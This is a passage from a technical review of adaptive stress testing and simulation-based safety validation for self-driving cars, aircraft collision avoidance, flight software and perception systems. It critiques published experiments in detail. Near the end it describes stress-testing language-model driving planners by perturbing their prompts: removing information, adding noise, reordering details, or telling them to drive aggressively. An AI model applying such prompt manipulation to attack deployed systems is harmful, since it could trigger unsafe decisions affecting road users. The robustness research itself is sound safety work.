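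*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) searches for a description of failures instead of a single path. Each description is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, which combines conditions on a quantity with a time interval and words such as "always" and "eventually". A genetic algorithm samples runs that fit each description and selects for descriptions whose runs end in likely failures.

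In one test, a car waits to turn left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The best description was that the oncoming driver switches on the turn signal in the first time step but drives straight on. The car expects the other driver to turn, pulls out, and collides in 99.4% of such runs. In the disturbance model, the signal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing at each step, so this single mistake would cause about one collision per thousand encounters from that starting state. The description also makes blame easy to discuss. The other driver gave a false signal, but people do leave their signals on by accident, and a careful driver wouldn't rely on the signal alone.

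The method was less successful at producing readable descriptions for the pedestrian crossing, where disturbances are continuous. The best description fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at exactly 0.019 and −0.026 metres per second squared in the two directions throughout the run. Every run that fitted this description ended in a collision, but it describes one particular walk rather than a general kind of failure. A range of accelerations would be more useful to an engineer, even if some runs within it ended safely.

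## Search without a distance signal, and in slow simulators

Nearly every search described so far used a miss distance to guide the agent until it found its first failure. Some failures have no such measure. If a car's planning software occasionally freezes, for example, a run in which it almost froze may look exactly like a normal one. In other cases the tester has a good measure, but the simulator is too slow for the agent to make the thousands of runs it needs to learn.

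### How an agent learns to do nothing unusual

A learning task has *sparse rewards* if the learner rarely receives a reward that helps it find a solution. AST without a miss distance is a particularly awkward case because the agent is rewarded at every step for choosing likely disturbances, whether or not they bring it closer to a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer warn that the agent may keep choosing likely disturbances and never find a failure.

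Suppose a policy gradient is computed from a batch of two runs, neither of which ends in failure. The penalties for unlikely disturbances add up to 80 in the first run and 120 in the second, and each run also gets a penalty of 100,000 for not failing. Their totals are −100,080 and −100,120, so their advantages over the average are +20 and −20. The penalty for not failing cancels out, whatever its size. The update therefore makes the first run's disturbances more probable, although that run came no closer to a failure. Training also adjusts the spread of the disturbances, so after many such updates the network rarely generates unusual ones.

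The signal is weak even when a few runs fail. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient, one from all samples and one that sets the contribution of every uncritical sample to zero. If critical samples have probability P, the first estimate has at least 1/P times the variance of the second, or at least a million times when P is one in a million. The result assumes that uncritical samples contribute nothing on average and that individual gradients are about equally large in both groups. The variance grows in inverse proportion to P, which Liu and Feng describe as exponential in the rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm.

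### Returning to a promising point before exploring

In his doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), Koren proposes a different search method, Go-Explore, for problems without a steady reward signal. Ecoffet and four colleagues introduced it in *Go-Explore* (2019). The method stores the situations it has reached, returns to one of them, and explores from there. It set records on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must complete several subtasks in order before earning any reward, and random play may never find the right sequence.

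Koren and Kochenderfer adapted Go-Explore to AST in 2020. Their program keeps a pool of *cells*, each storing the list of disturbances that led to it. For each run, the program picks a cell at random, giving higher-scoring cells a better chance. It resets the simulator, replays the cell's disturbances, and draws new ones uniformly from the allowed range until the run ends. Each new combination of time step and rounded disturbance becomes a cell. If the pool already contains that combination, the program keeps whichever history has the better score. As with lists of seeds, replaying works only if the same disturbances always produce the same run.

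The original algorithm identifies a cell by a compressed description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer used the time step and the rounded disturbance instead, so that the simulator could stay a black box. As a result, a cell no longer corresponds to a situation. At step 20, a pedestrian on the pavement and one in the middle of the road share a cell if their latest disturbances were about the same, and the pool keeps only one of the two histories. A tester who can read the pedestrian's position would probably do better to use it.

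A cell's score is its estimated value multiplied by a factor that favours rarely used cells. With the published settings, this factor is about 4.5 for a cell the program has visited once and never chosen as a starting point. It falls below 1.5 once the program has chosen the cell, and approaches 1 with further use. The value estimate adds the cell's reward to the value of the best cell that follows it. The tree search used on ACAS X instead averages over all continuations, so a single good continuation raises the estimate more in Go-Explore.

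Taken literally, the formula would give neglected cells lower scores. All rewards in AST with this kind of penalty are zero or negative, so the values are too, and multiplying a negative value by 4.5 lowers it. Koren and Kochenderfer's program presumably converts the values to positive numbers first, though they don't describe this step. Until the search finds a failure, the values contain no information about which cells are close to a failure, so early progress depends on restarting from many different points.

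### Training backward from a known failure

Go-Explore's second phase uses the *backward algorithm*, which Salimans and Chen developed in 2018 to learn Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. In AST, the demonstration is a path that ends in failure. The program replays the path until just before the end and trains a neural network to choose the remaining disturbances. It then repeatedly moves the starting point back and trains again, until the network chooses the disturbances for the whole run.

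This removes the cancellation described above. When runs start a few steps before a collision, slightly different disturbances often still cause it, so a batch contains both runs that fail and runs that don't, and the penalty for not failing distinguishes them. At each earlier starting point, the network can already finish the run and has to learn only a little more.

In games, this phase trains a player to cope with random variation. AST doesn't need this because the disturbances are the only source of randomness, so Koren and Kochenderfer use the phase to search among similar paths for a more likely failure. They also changed the rule for moving back. The original algorithm trains at each starting point until the network does at least as well as the demonstration, while theirs trains for a small fixed number of rounds, so the tester knows in advance how much training is needed. Under either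 rule, the network is unlikely to find a completely different kind of failure, even a far more probable one.

### Three versions of a pedestrian crossing

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and deep reinforcement learning (DRL) on the pedestrian crossing from their earlier work. Each run lasts up to five seconds.

| Crossing | Distance signal | Pedestrian's start, from centre of car's lane | Steps | DRL | Tree search | Go-Explore |
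|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | 4 m | 50 | likeliest collision | collision | least likely collision |
| Medium | no | 6 m | 50 | none | likelier collision | collision |
| Hard | no | 6 m | 100 | none | none | collision |

The backward algorithm improved every collision in the table. In the easy crossing, average disturbances already cause a collision, so the best possible total is zero. None of the three methods got close to zero alone. Backward training brought the paths from DRL and tree search close to zero, but Go-Explore's path was still less likely than the one DRL had found without backward training. Tree search with backward training also gave the best result in the medium crossing.

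The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance signal. Compared with the easy crossing, the medium one removes the signal and also starts the pedestrian two metres farther away, where average disturbances no longer cause a collision. Koren and Kochenderfer didn't run DRL from the farther start with the signal. The missing signal is still a plausible explanation for DRL's failure, given how policy gradients work.

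The way each method sampled disturbances may also have mattered. Tree search and Go-Explore drew them uniformly from the allowed range, which makes large disturbances common, while the network drew them from a Gaussian distribution that it could narrow. The comparison doesn't include a purely random search with uniform draws, which might also have found a collision in the medium crossing.

Doubling the number of steps lengthens the search and also makes a collision less likely in a random run. Each random acceleration in the hard crossing lasts half as long as in the medium one, so the accelerations cancel each other more thoroughly, and the pedestrian's random drift is smaller by a factor of √2. If a collision required a drift of three standard deviations in the medium crossing, it would happen in one run out of 740. In the hard crossing, the same drift would be 4.2 standard deviations,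 which happens in one run out of 90,000. A tester could avoid much of this difficulty by holding each disturbance for several steps.

All three methods had a small budget of 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulator steps, as it evidently does in a later study with the same software, each method had 50,000 steps, or about 500 full-length runs of the hard crossing. Tree search used far more than that in two of the three 2018 driving scenarios. Its failure in the hard crossing therefore shows only that Go-Explore was faster, and a longer search might have succeeded.

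The backward algorithm ran for the same number of iterations but used batches of 5,000, which gave it ten times as much simulation as the search that supplied its demonstration. DRL was still improving on the easy crossing when its budget ran out, so some of its later gain with the backward algorithm may come from the extra simulation. This is less likely for tree search and Go-Explore, which improved little on that crossing after their first collision.

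### Guidance from people and from critical moments

Experts who can't write down a formula for danger may still recognize it when they see it. Du and Driggs-Campbell use such judgements through the neural network that they trained on labelled motorway traffic. They run it several times on each situation, with slightly different weights each time, and get a mean μ and a variance σ² for the predicted danger. The agent's reward at each step is

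(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h,

where β is a fixed weight and h is a measure based on the distance to the car ahead. The intention is that h takes over when the network is unsure. But predictions between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the network keeps at least three quarters of the weight however unsure it is.

Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried to do without the labels by using the tested car's own estimates of how good each manoeuvre was. They called a situation critical if the best manoeuvre was much better than the average one. This definition produced only slightly more unsafe behaviour than the distance measure. They explain that a car with traffic on both sides and a comfortable gap ahead has one good option and several terrible ones, so its situation counts as critical although nothing is wrong. Just before an unavoidable crash, all options are equally bad, so the situation doesn't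 count as critical.

The labels led to failures with more unsafe driving, but the study doesn't show that they help an agent find its first failure. The reward as printed gives minus infinity to any run that ends without a failure, however many dangerous moments it contains, so the labels can affect only the choice among failing runs. A tester who wants to use the labels in place of a miss distance needs to make that penalty finite.

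*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses critical moments to select the training data and leaves the reward unchanged. The program deletes the uncritical steps from each run and joins the remaining ones. In one test, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. The program discarded 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained with the same algorithm on all the data made no progress.

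The comparison is clean because only the training data differed. But the program must identify which steps are critical, and Feng and colleagues do this with a generous estimate of the chance of a crash within, for instance, the next second. Such an estimate is a kind of distance signal, and it wouldn't help with planning software that freezes without warning. The method also doesn't carry over directly to AST, which penalizes unlikely disturbances at every step. In Feng and colleagues' test, uncritical steps don't affect the reward. If the program deletes those steps in AST, the agent is no longer penalized for unlikely disturbances during them.

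Exploration also becomes easier when the agent makes fewer decisions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tests a ship's collision avoidance system with an agent that sets intermediate waypoints for other ships instead of steering them at every step. The reward encourages interception but discourages abrupt changes of course. Because the agent observes only part of the simulator's state, it uses a recurrent network to retain information from earlier observations. The trained agent remained effective against another version of the collision avoidance system, which also reduces the amount of simulation needed.

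### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

NVIDIA's simulator DriveSim models a vehicle's dynamics in detail and generates images for the vehicle's perception software. An AST search in DriveSim took ten hours to make 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 44,800 steps that DRL needed to find a collision in a much simpler simulator would take more than four and a half days.

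To shorten such searches, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer first run AST in a faster, less detailed simulator until it finds a failure (*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*). They then replay the disturbances in the detailed simulator and use the resulting path as the demonstration for the backward algorithm. The path doesn't have to end in failure there, as long as a similar one does, because the network can depart from the demonstration while it learns.

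In this version, training starts ten steps before the end. Whenever a batch contains a failure, the starting point moves back four steps. If the network reaches a limit on training rounds without a failure, the starting point moves back anyway, but after five such moves in a row the program rejects the demonstration as a *spurious failure*, one that exists only because the fast simulator is inaccurate. Rejection usually takes little computing time, since the early runs are only a few steps long.

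Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer tested the method on a pedestrian crossing with several pairs of simulators. In the time-step case, the faster simulator uses time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, and the program repeats each of its disturbances five times. In the dynamics case, the faster simulator rounds every quantity to one decimal place. In the tracker case, it leaves out the filter that smooths the car's sensor readings. In the perception case, the detailed simulator adds a laser scanner and software that builds a map from the scanner's measurements. The table gives the number of steps to the first failure.

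| Case | Cheap simulator | Detailed, DRL alone | Detailed, backward algorithm with new network | Detailed, backward algorithm with network from cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Dynamics | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

In the perception case, the two simulators take different disturbances, so the network from the less detailed one doesn't fit the detailed one. A new network also gave its largest reduction in steps in the detailed simulator here, using less than 5% as many as DRL.

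Variation in the direct searches is too small to explain the gaps. The detailed simulator appears to be the same in the first three cases, and DRL needed about the same number of steps in each. Networks trained in the low-fidelity simulator are less dependable. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer saw several cases, not included in the table, in which such a network never found a failure but a new one did. They suspect that the network had already narrowed its range of disturbances too far in the low-fidelity simulator. They advise trying the trained network first and starting again with a new one if it fails, in which case the tester has to run both searches.

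The DriveSim test used 265,450 steps in the fast simulator before the 4,060 in DriveSim. It shows that AST can run in an industrial simulator, but not how many DriveSim steps the method saved, because nobody ran DRL alone there for comparison. The system under test was the simple driver model from the crossing experiments, and finding a collision could take far longer with commercial driving software.

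In the four cases with a direct comparison, the backward algorithm also found failures that were more likely than those DRL alone found. But these are the first failures each search found, and they may be far from the most likely ones. Most have total rewards between about −730 and −820 in runs of up to 50 steps. The best collisions in the 2019 study of a similar crossing had totals between about −90 and −150, although the two studies may have scaled their rewards differently.

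### What the cheap steps may cost

The saving is smaller when the steps in the fast simulator are also counted. In the dynamics case, with the network from the fast simulator, the method saves 46,800 − 2,840 = 43,960 detailed steps but uses 57,200 fast ones. It therefore reduces total computing time only if a fast step takes less than 43,960 / 57,200, or about 77%, of the time of a detailed one. The same calculation gives a limit for each case.

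| Case | With network from cheap simulator | With new network |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 116% | 98% |
| Dynamics | 77% | 59% |
| Tracker | 38% | 23% |
| Perception | not possible | 129% |

A limit above 100% means the method would save computation even if both simulators were equally slow. In the tracker case, the search in the faster simulator took two and a half times as many steps as DRL alone took in the detailed one, so the method saves computation only if each step in the faster simulator takes much less computation.

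For DriveSim, the time spent in the simpler simulator hardly matters. If each step took a millisecond, all 265,450 would take under five minutes. But *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of simulators in which a test in the simpler one was only 1.8 to 4 times faster than in the detailed one, probably in part because the driving software has to run in both. Transfer in the tracker case would take about 45% longer than searching the detailed simulator directly if the simpler one were 1.8 times faster, and about 31% less time if it were 4 times faster.

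A low-fidelity simulator can also direct the search toward the wrong failures. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer hope that most failures in the detailed simulator also exist in the low-fidelity one, but acknowledge that some may have no close counterpart there. They accept this when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but not when it is to estimate the total probability of failure.

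Sorokin and colleagues provide some evidence against that hope. They ran 592 traffic scenarios in both a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, using two driving systems. The outcome was the same in both simulators for 78.5% of the scenarios with one system and 62.3% with the other, but that shared outcome was nearly always a pass. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators, which is roughly one in twenty of those that ended in failure in at least one. The backward algorithm may do better than this suggests, since it needs only a similar failure.

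It matters which kind of disagreement is more common, because a spurious failure wastes some time, while a missed one may never be found. Sorokin and colleagues write that the faster simulators missed failures more often than they reported spurious ones, but the precision and recall figures in their footnote imply the opposite.

### Choosing a simulator for each test

SimFusion switches between a fast simulator and a detailed one throughout the search. Sorokin and colleagues first run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the two will agree. A genetic algorithm then proposes new scenarios. If the classifier predicts agreement with at least moderate confidence, the program uses the fast simulator. Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator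 confirmed. The surrogate method, an older alternative, trains a model to predict a test's result and skips the simulation when the prediction seems reliable.

| Method | Emergency braking, 3 hours | Cut-in, 2.5 hours | Lane change, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Surrogate | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

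Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, because SimFusion beat a version that chose between the simulators at random. But in the lane-change scenario, SimFusion found only 22% more failures than the random version. The random version therefore found about 36, still more than twice as many as the detailed simulator alone, so most of the improvement there seems to come simply from using both simulators.

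Collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours for one driving system. Spreading that time over six searches raises the average time per confirmed failure in emergency braking from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly longer than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone, so the method saves time only when the tester reuses the classifier. The method also misses failures. In a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in the faster simulator and had never been run in the detailed one, 20% turned out to be failures.

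SimFusion counts failures regardless of how likely they are, and it chooses a scenario's settings once at the start instead of choosing a disturbance at every step. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) also searches over settings. It builds a statistical model of the least detailed simulator's safety score, then models the error between each simulator and the next more detailed one. The program uses these models to choose which settings to try and in which simulator, so it can use some detailed runs to learn where the less detailed simulators are wrong.

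*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) is closer to AST because it uses reinforcement learning from a single starting situation. Its candidate failures may come from any of the simulators, so at the end the program checks each one against the most detailed simulator and rejects any that are impossible there. Under the Markov assumption, it can check each step of a path separately instead of reproducing the whole path.

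*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) again uses likelihood as a criterion. It treats a simulator, or an older version of the system, as a stand-in that is easier to test than the real one. A model learns from a few tests of the real system how to correct the stand-in's results in each region of scenarios. The program then chooses further tests that are realistic, likely to fail, and different from one another. On driving, robot manipulation and a quadruped robot's speed control, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

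## The disturbance model: what may be disturbed and how likely it is

The disturbance model supplies the probability of each disturbance, so which failure is most likely depends on the tester's assumptions. A more detailed simulator shows more accurately how a car or an aircraft responds to a disturbance, but it doesn't show how often that disturbance occurs.

Small changes to those assumptions can change which failure ranks first. In the pedestrian crossing test by Koren and colleagues, the pedestrian's sideways acceleration has a spread of 0.01 and each sensor error has a spread of 0.1. Suppose a search finds two paths of equal length that end in a collision. One requires a single sideways acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared, and the other requires the car to misread the pedestrian's position once by 0.3 metres. If the spreads are standard deviations, the acceleration is five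 standard deviations from its mean and the sensor error is three, so the sensor error path has about 3,000 times the density of the acceleration path. If the tester had chosen a spread of 0.02 for the acceleration, the acceleration path would rank first, with about four times the density of the sensor error path.

The published description is also ambiguous about the spreads. Koren and colleagues call them diagonal elements of a covariance matrix, which are normally variances. If they are variances, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.32, and both disturbances are quite ordinary because they are smaller than one standard deviation.

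### Radar tracks and hand-picked spreads

The aircraft tests use far more data. Stroeve explains in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), that the usual encounter models are Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each variable depends on a few of the others. The variables include altitude, airspeed, turn rate, vertical speed and the angle at which the aircraft meet, and the modellers set the probabilities from large collections of radar recordings. The rarer fast turns are in the recordings, the more a search that uses the model penalizes them.

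The pedestrian model is a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and no correlation between its components. Koren and colleagues chose the spreads so that pedestrians would cross the road with some sideways movement. They acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on where the pedestrian and the car are and on how attentive the pedestrian is, and they leave a more realistic model to future work. The model also treats sensor errors as uncorrelated, although a single fault could easily distort a pedestrian's measured position and velocity together.

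A model fitted to data can still be wrong for the system under test. According to Stroeve, the developers of ACAS Xu, the version for remotely piloted aircraft, had too few radar observations of drones, so they also used encounter models of manned aircraft. Drones may routinely make manoeuvres that are rare for airliners.

### A steady push and a jitter

Lee and colleagues assume that, given the simulator's current state, each disturbance is independent of earlier ones. In the pedestrian model, the distribution doesn't depend on the state either, so each acceleration is drawn independently of what the pedestrian did a tenth of a second earlier.

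Suppose a pedestrian accelerates by one standard deviation in the same direction for 20 steps. If the accelerations are independent, each step lowers the log-density by ½, so the path's density is e^−10, or about 1/22,000, times that of an undisturbed path. In a correlated model, each acceleration could instead be 0.9 times the previous one plus a random part, with the same overall spread. The table shows the path's log-density relative to an undisturbed path under both models.

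| Accelerations over 20 steps | Independent steps | Correlated steps |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, always in the same direction | −10 | −1 |
| One standard deviation, switching direction at every step | −10 | −181 |

The independent model assigns the same likelihood to a steady push as to a jitter of the same size. The correlated model is much closer to how people move, so the independent one greatly understates how likely a sustained manoeuvre is. A steady push is also more dangerous, because accelerations in alternating directions largely cancel out.

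The size of the error depends on the time step. If the simulator uses steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the same two-second push takes four steps and lowers the log-density by 2 instead of 10, even though the pedestrian behaves the same way.

The problem is worse for sensor faults that persist. If an altimeter reads one standard deviation too high for 50 seconds, with one reading per second, the fault lowers the log-density by 25 under a model that draws each reading's error independently. Stroeve's simulations draw an altimeter's constant error once, at the start of the encounter, so the same fault lowers the log-density by only ½. They also include a second error that changes at every step but is correlated with its previous value.

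A tester can correct this within AST by making the fault part of the simulator's state. For example, a fault might start with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at any step, then continue at each later step with a probability of 0.99. A fault lasting 50 steps then lowers the log-likelihood by 9.7, nearly all of it at the first step. The pilots' commands in the ACAS X tests work similarly, because the encounter model describes how commands change from one second to the next.

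### What the ACAS X tests left out

Pilots in the ACAS X simulator don't respond to traffic alerts, so failures caused by sudden manoeuvres rank too high, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The simulator also omits sensor noise, which gives any failure that requires a sensor error a probability of zero. The search can't find such a failure, however common it is in practice.

The likelihood also leaves out how the aircraft reached their starting positions. In one ACAS X failure that didn't occur with TCAS, two aircraft start out heading away from each other but turning toward each other, and they have a near mid-air collision (NMAC) 40 seconds later. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether aircraft could get into that starting position.

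The choice of encounters also affects how much ACAS Xa improves on TCAS. In the evaluations that Lee and colleagues reproduce, it reduced the probability of an NMAC by between 17% and 54%, depending on the set.

### Small sensor errors with large effects

Analysts usually simulate each encounter once with perfect sensors, then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical distance and count how often the result is an NMAC. The developers of ACAS Xa also used this method for validation. To measure what this simpler treatment of sensor errors can miss, Stroeve put the altimeter errors into the simulation, where they could change the advisories.

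Both methods used the same kind of error, a constant altimeter offset drawn from a normal distribution. Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters between two aircraft with the same equipment, at about 12,000 feet. Without avoidance, every pair would come within NMAC range. The table shows how much higher the NMAC probability was with the errors inside the simulation.

| Encounters | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
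|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

One encounter from the study shows how the usual method goes wrong. Two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending, and only one pilot follows the advisories. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa first advises this pilot to keep descending and five seconds later to climb, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With certain sensor errors, the second advisory is to descend faster, and an NMAC follows. The two altimeters' combined error has a standard deviation of 76 feet. If this error were only added afterwards, it would have to be nearly 17 standard deviations from zero to produce an NMAC, so the usual method would in effect rule one out.

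The percentages are relative increases within artificial sets of encounters, which Stroeve did not weight by how often they occur in real traffic. The 63% increase is also less alarming than it looks, because sensor errors added very little to the total risk in encounters with horizontal turns only. Stroeve suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that ACAS Xa may be more sensitive because its developers tuned it using the simpler method.

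In Stroeve's simulations, variation in pilots' responses was typically the largest source of NMAC risk for both TCAS and ACAS Xa, and sensor errors were mostly the smallest. Pilots varied in how quickly and strongly they responded, and in some simulations they could ignore advisories. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically if both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart if one of them ignored the advisories. If that pilot responded slowly instead, an NMAC followed, because ACAS Xa reversed its advisory just as the pilot began to obey the first one.

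This suggests that leaving out variation in response times was a more serious omission from the AST experiments than leaving out sensor noise. A tester could make each pilot's delay a disturbance with its own probability distribution, and the search could then find badly timed responses like this one.

### Waypoints and wind for a flight computer

A disturbance can be a route or the wind along it, as well as a movement or a sensor error. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* describes a test of software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The agent chooses twelve waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each. The software fails if the length of a predicted turn differs by more than 10 feet from the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius.

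The disturbance model is again an independent Gaussian. An expert set the mean distance between waypoints at 50 nautical miles, with a standard deviation of 30, and the testers fitted the wind distribution to weather data. This model produces strange flight plans. Twelve legs of 50 nautical miles make a route about twice as long as the direct distance between the airports, and about one sampled distance in twenty is negative.

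The agent receives its whole reward at the end of each run:

- log p − d if the software passes;
- 100 × (log p − d) if it fails.

Here p is the likelihood of the waypoints and winds. The miss distance d is positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and it becomes more negative as the discrepancy grows.

This reward no longer favours the most likely failure. Doubling the discrepancy lowers d by 69, which outweighs a likelihood ratio of 10^30. The factor of 100 can also make a failure score lower than a pass. With the published spreads, the log-density of twelve ordinary waypoints is about −240, so a failure just over the threshold scores about −24,000, while a pass with a typical d of 400 scores about −640. A failure scores better than that pass only if its discrepancy is more than about 100 feet.

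In 5,000 runs, the tree search found 4,394 failures. Direct Monte Carlo found 5 in the same number of runs, and the cross-entropy method, which shifts its sampling toward failures, found 24. The testers also tried 5,000 samples from a database of real routes and found no failures.

The search clearly found far more failures than direct Monte Carlo, but the evidence that those failures were more likely is weak. The study reports that they were about an order of magnitude more likely, based on a relative value of 13.1. The study's formula for this value divides one log-likelihood by another, but its value for the cross-entropy method, 4.5 × 10^−161, makes sense only as a ratio of likelihoods. If 13.1 is also a ratio of likelihoods, it corresponds to a difference of 2.6 in log-likelihood, which is smaller than the difference of about 5 between random flight plans from this model. Direct Monte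 Carlo also supplied only five failures for comparison.

Many failures occurred because two consecutive waypoints were identical. In others, the waypoints were different but close together. In one example, they were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past its intended end. Engineers can use such a result even if the disturbance model is poor, because the software should either handle these waypoints correctly or reject them. But the likelihoods don't reliably show how often a pilot would encounter the fault, and the absence of failures on real routes suggests it would be rare.

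### Camera images

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* disturbs the images that a neural network receives and searches for the likeliest sequence of changes that makes the network fail to control the vehicle. Images make it harder to choose a disturbance model, because neighbouring pixels usually change together. If a tester models each pixel's change as independent, a shadow that darkens 100 pixels by one standard deviation each has a density e^50 times lower than no change at all. Random specks of the same strength have the same density, although shadows are common.

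A generative model, which learns from real images to produce new ones, could assign realistic changes a higher probability than random specks. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tested such a model with a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. From nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with generated and real images, always staying on the runway and ending near its centre. This shows that the generated images are realistic enough for ordinary taxiing. But AST would concentrate on unusual images, and nine uneventful runs provide little evidence about how realistic those are.

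### Lidar in the rain

The probabilities for testing perception software can come from the physics of the sensor. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) tests software that uses lidar (a laser scanner) to detect vehicles, track them and predict where they will go. It adds simulated rain to 123 traffic scenes recorded in clear weather. The rain removes some lidar points, shifts others and creates false ones where the beam hits a drop, and the rain model calculates the likelihood of each change. The traffic follows the recording, so the search can cause wrong estimates but not a collision.

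A tracking failure is a position error of more than two metres or a lost vehicle. A prediction failure occurs when the software's five most confident predictions all miss a vehicle's final position by more than 15 metres. The table shows the share of scenes in which each method found a failure that occurred only with rain. Random search had the same number of iterations as AST.

| Rain and type of failure | Random search | AST |
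|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 25.1% | 51.2% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, tracking or prediction | 22.1% | 31.7% |
| 5 to 15 mm per hour, prediction only | 21.9% | 29.3% |

AST's advantage is clear in heavy rain but less certain in lighter rain, where chance could explain much of the gap. All the failures in the first two rows were tracking failures, because the software lost track of a vehicle before its prediction for that vehicle could go badly wrong. In one prediction failure, a car accelerating straight ahead appeared to be turning into the automated car's lane, which could make the automated car brake unnecessarily.

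Delecki and colleagues also ran an adversarial attack that removes the lidar points most important for recognizing a vehicle. It found failures in 69.1% of scenes. This higher rate doesn't make it the better test for rain, because the attack removed a much larger share of the points on the vehicles and didn't model how likely that was.

The likelihoods assume rain at the chosen rates. To compare how likely a failure is in a downpour and in drizzle, a tester would also need to know how often each kind of rain occurs where the car drives.

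A simpler experiment shows how unnatural the most likely path can be. Delecki and colleagues let each lidar point on one vehicle disappear independently with a probability of 0.1 at each step. AST found that removing 15 points in a single step made the vehicle appear to face almost the opposite way, while the adversarial attack removed 112 points over several steps. Each missing point makes a path nine times less likely under this model, so AST's path is far more likely than the attack's. But a vehicle with 150 points would normally lose about 15 in every step. A real sensor would almost never produce data like that in the most likely path, which is perfect except where a disturbance is needed to cause the failure.

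The independence assumption also leaves out dirt on the sensor, which would hide the same points for minutes. Under this assumption, removing ten particular points for 20 steps would make a path 9^200 times less likely than removing none.

### Language models as drivers

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied AST to language models that choose a car's next manoeuvre from a written description of the traffic. The agent can remove the position, speed, acceleration or lane information, add noise, change the order of the details, remove the worked examples, or instruct the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. Each step of the search makes a further change to the prompt, while the traffic stays frozen at one moment.

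For each version of the prompt, the model makes five decisions, and the program calculates a score for undesirable behaviour. Of the three scores, two measure how much the decisions differ, as a sign of uncertainty, and the third measures how badly they turn out in the driving simulator. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the score, so the rewards add up to the final score. The reward doesn't depend on how likely a disturbance is, so the agent isn't penalized for removing all but one source of information. This is falsification with AST's search method, and it produces the worst prompt the search could find rather than the likeliest bad one. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could penalize the removal of sensors that rarely fail.

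Each situation has only 240 possible versions of the prompt, so Chakraborty and colleagues could compare a search of all 240 with searches of 60. They tested three small open models in 20 situations each. The table shows the average share of versions for which a model gave at least three different decisions in five attempts, for searches that used one of the two uncertainty scores.

| Model | Whole space | 60 versions, deep search | 60 versions, shallow search |
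|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60% | 63% | 61% |
| Dolphin | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Qwen | 24% | 20% | 20% |

The partial searches give a good picture of the whole space for a quarter of the work, but so would a random sample of 60 versions, so this doesn't support the conclusion by Chakraborty and colleagues that the searches are efficient. If the search were steering toward uncertain decisions, it would find a much higher share of them than the whole space contains, and it doesn't. The experiment still shows that these models often change their decisions when the wording or the available information changes, which is a good reason not to let them drive.

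To add likelihoods, a developer would have to separate two kinds of change. Sensor failures and noise are chance events, and the developer can estimate how often they occur. The instructions, the examples and the order of the details are the developer's choices, so they don't need a probability. The developer can test each combination and avoid the bad ones.

### Better models and ways to check them

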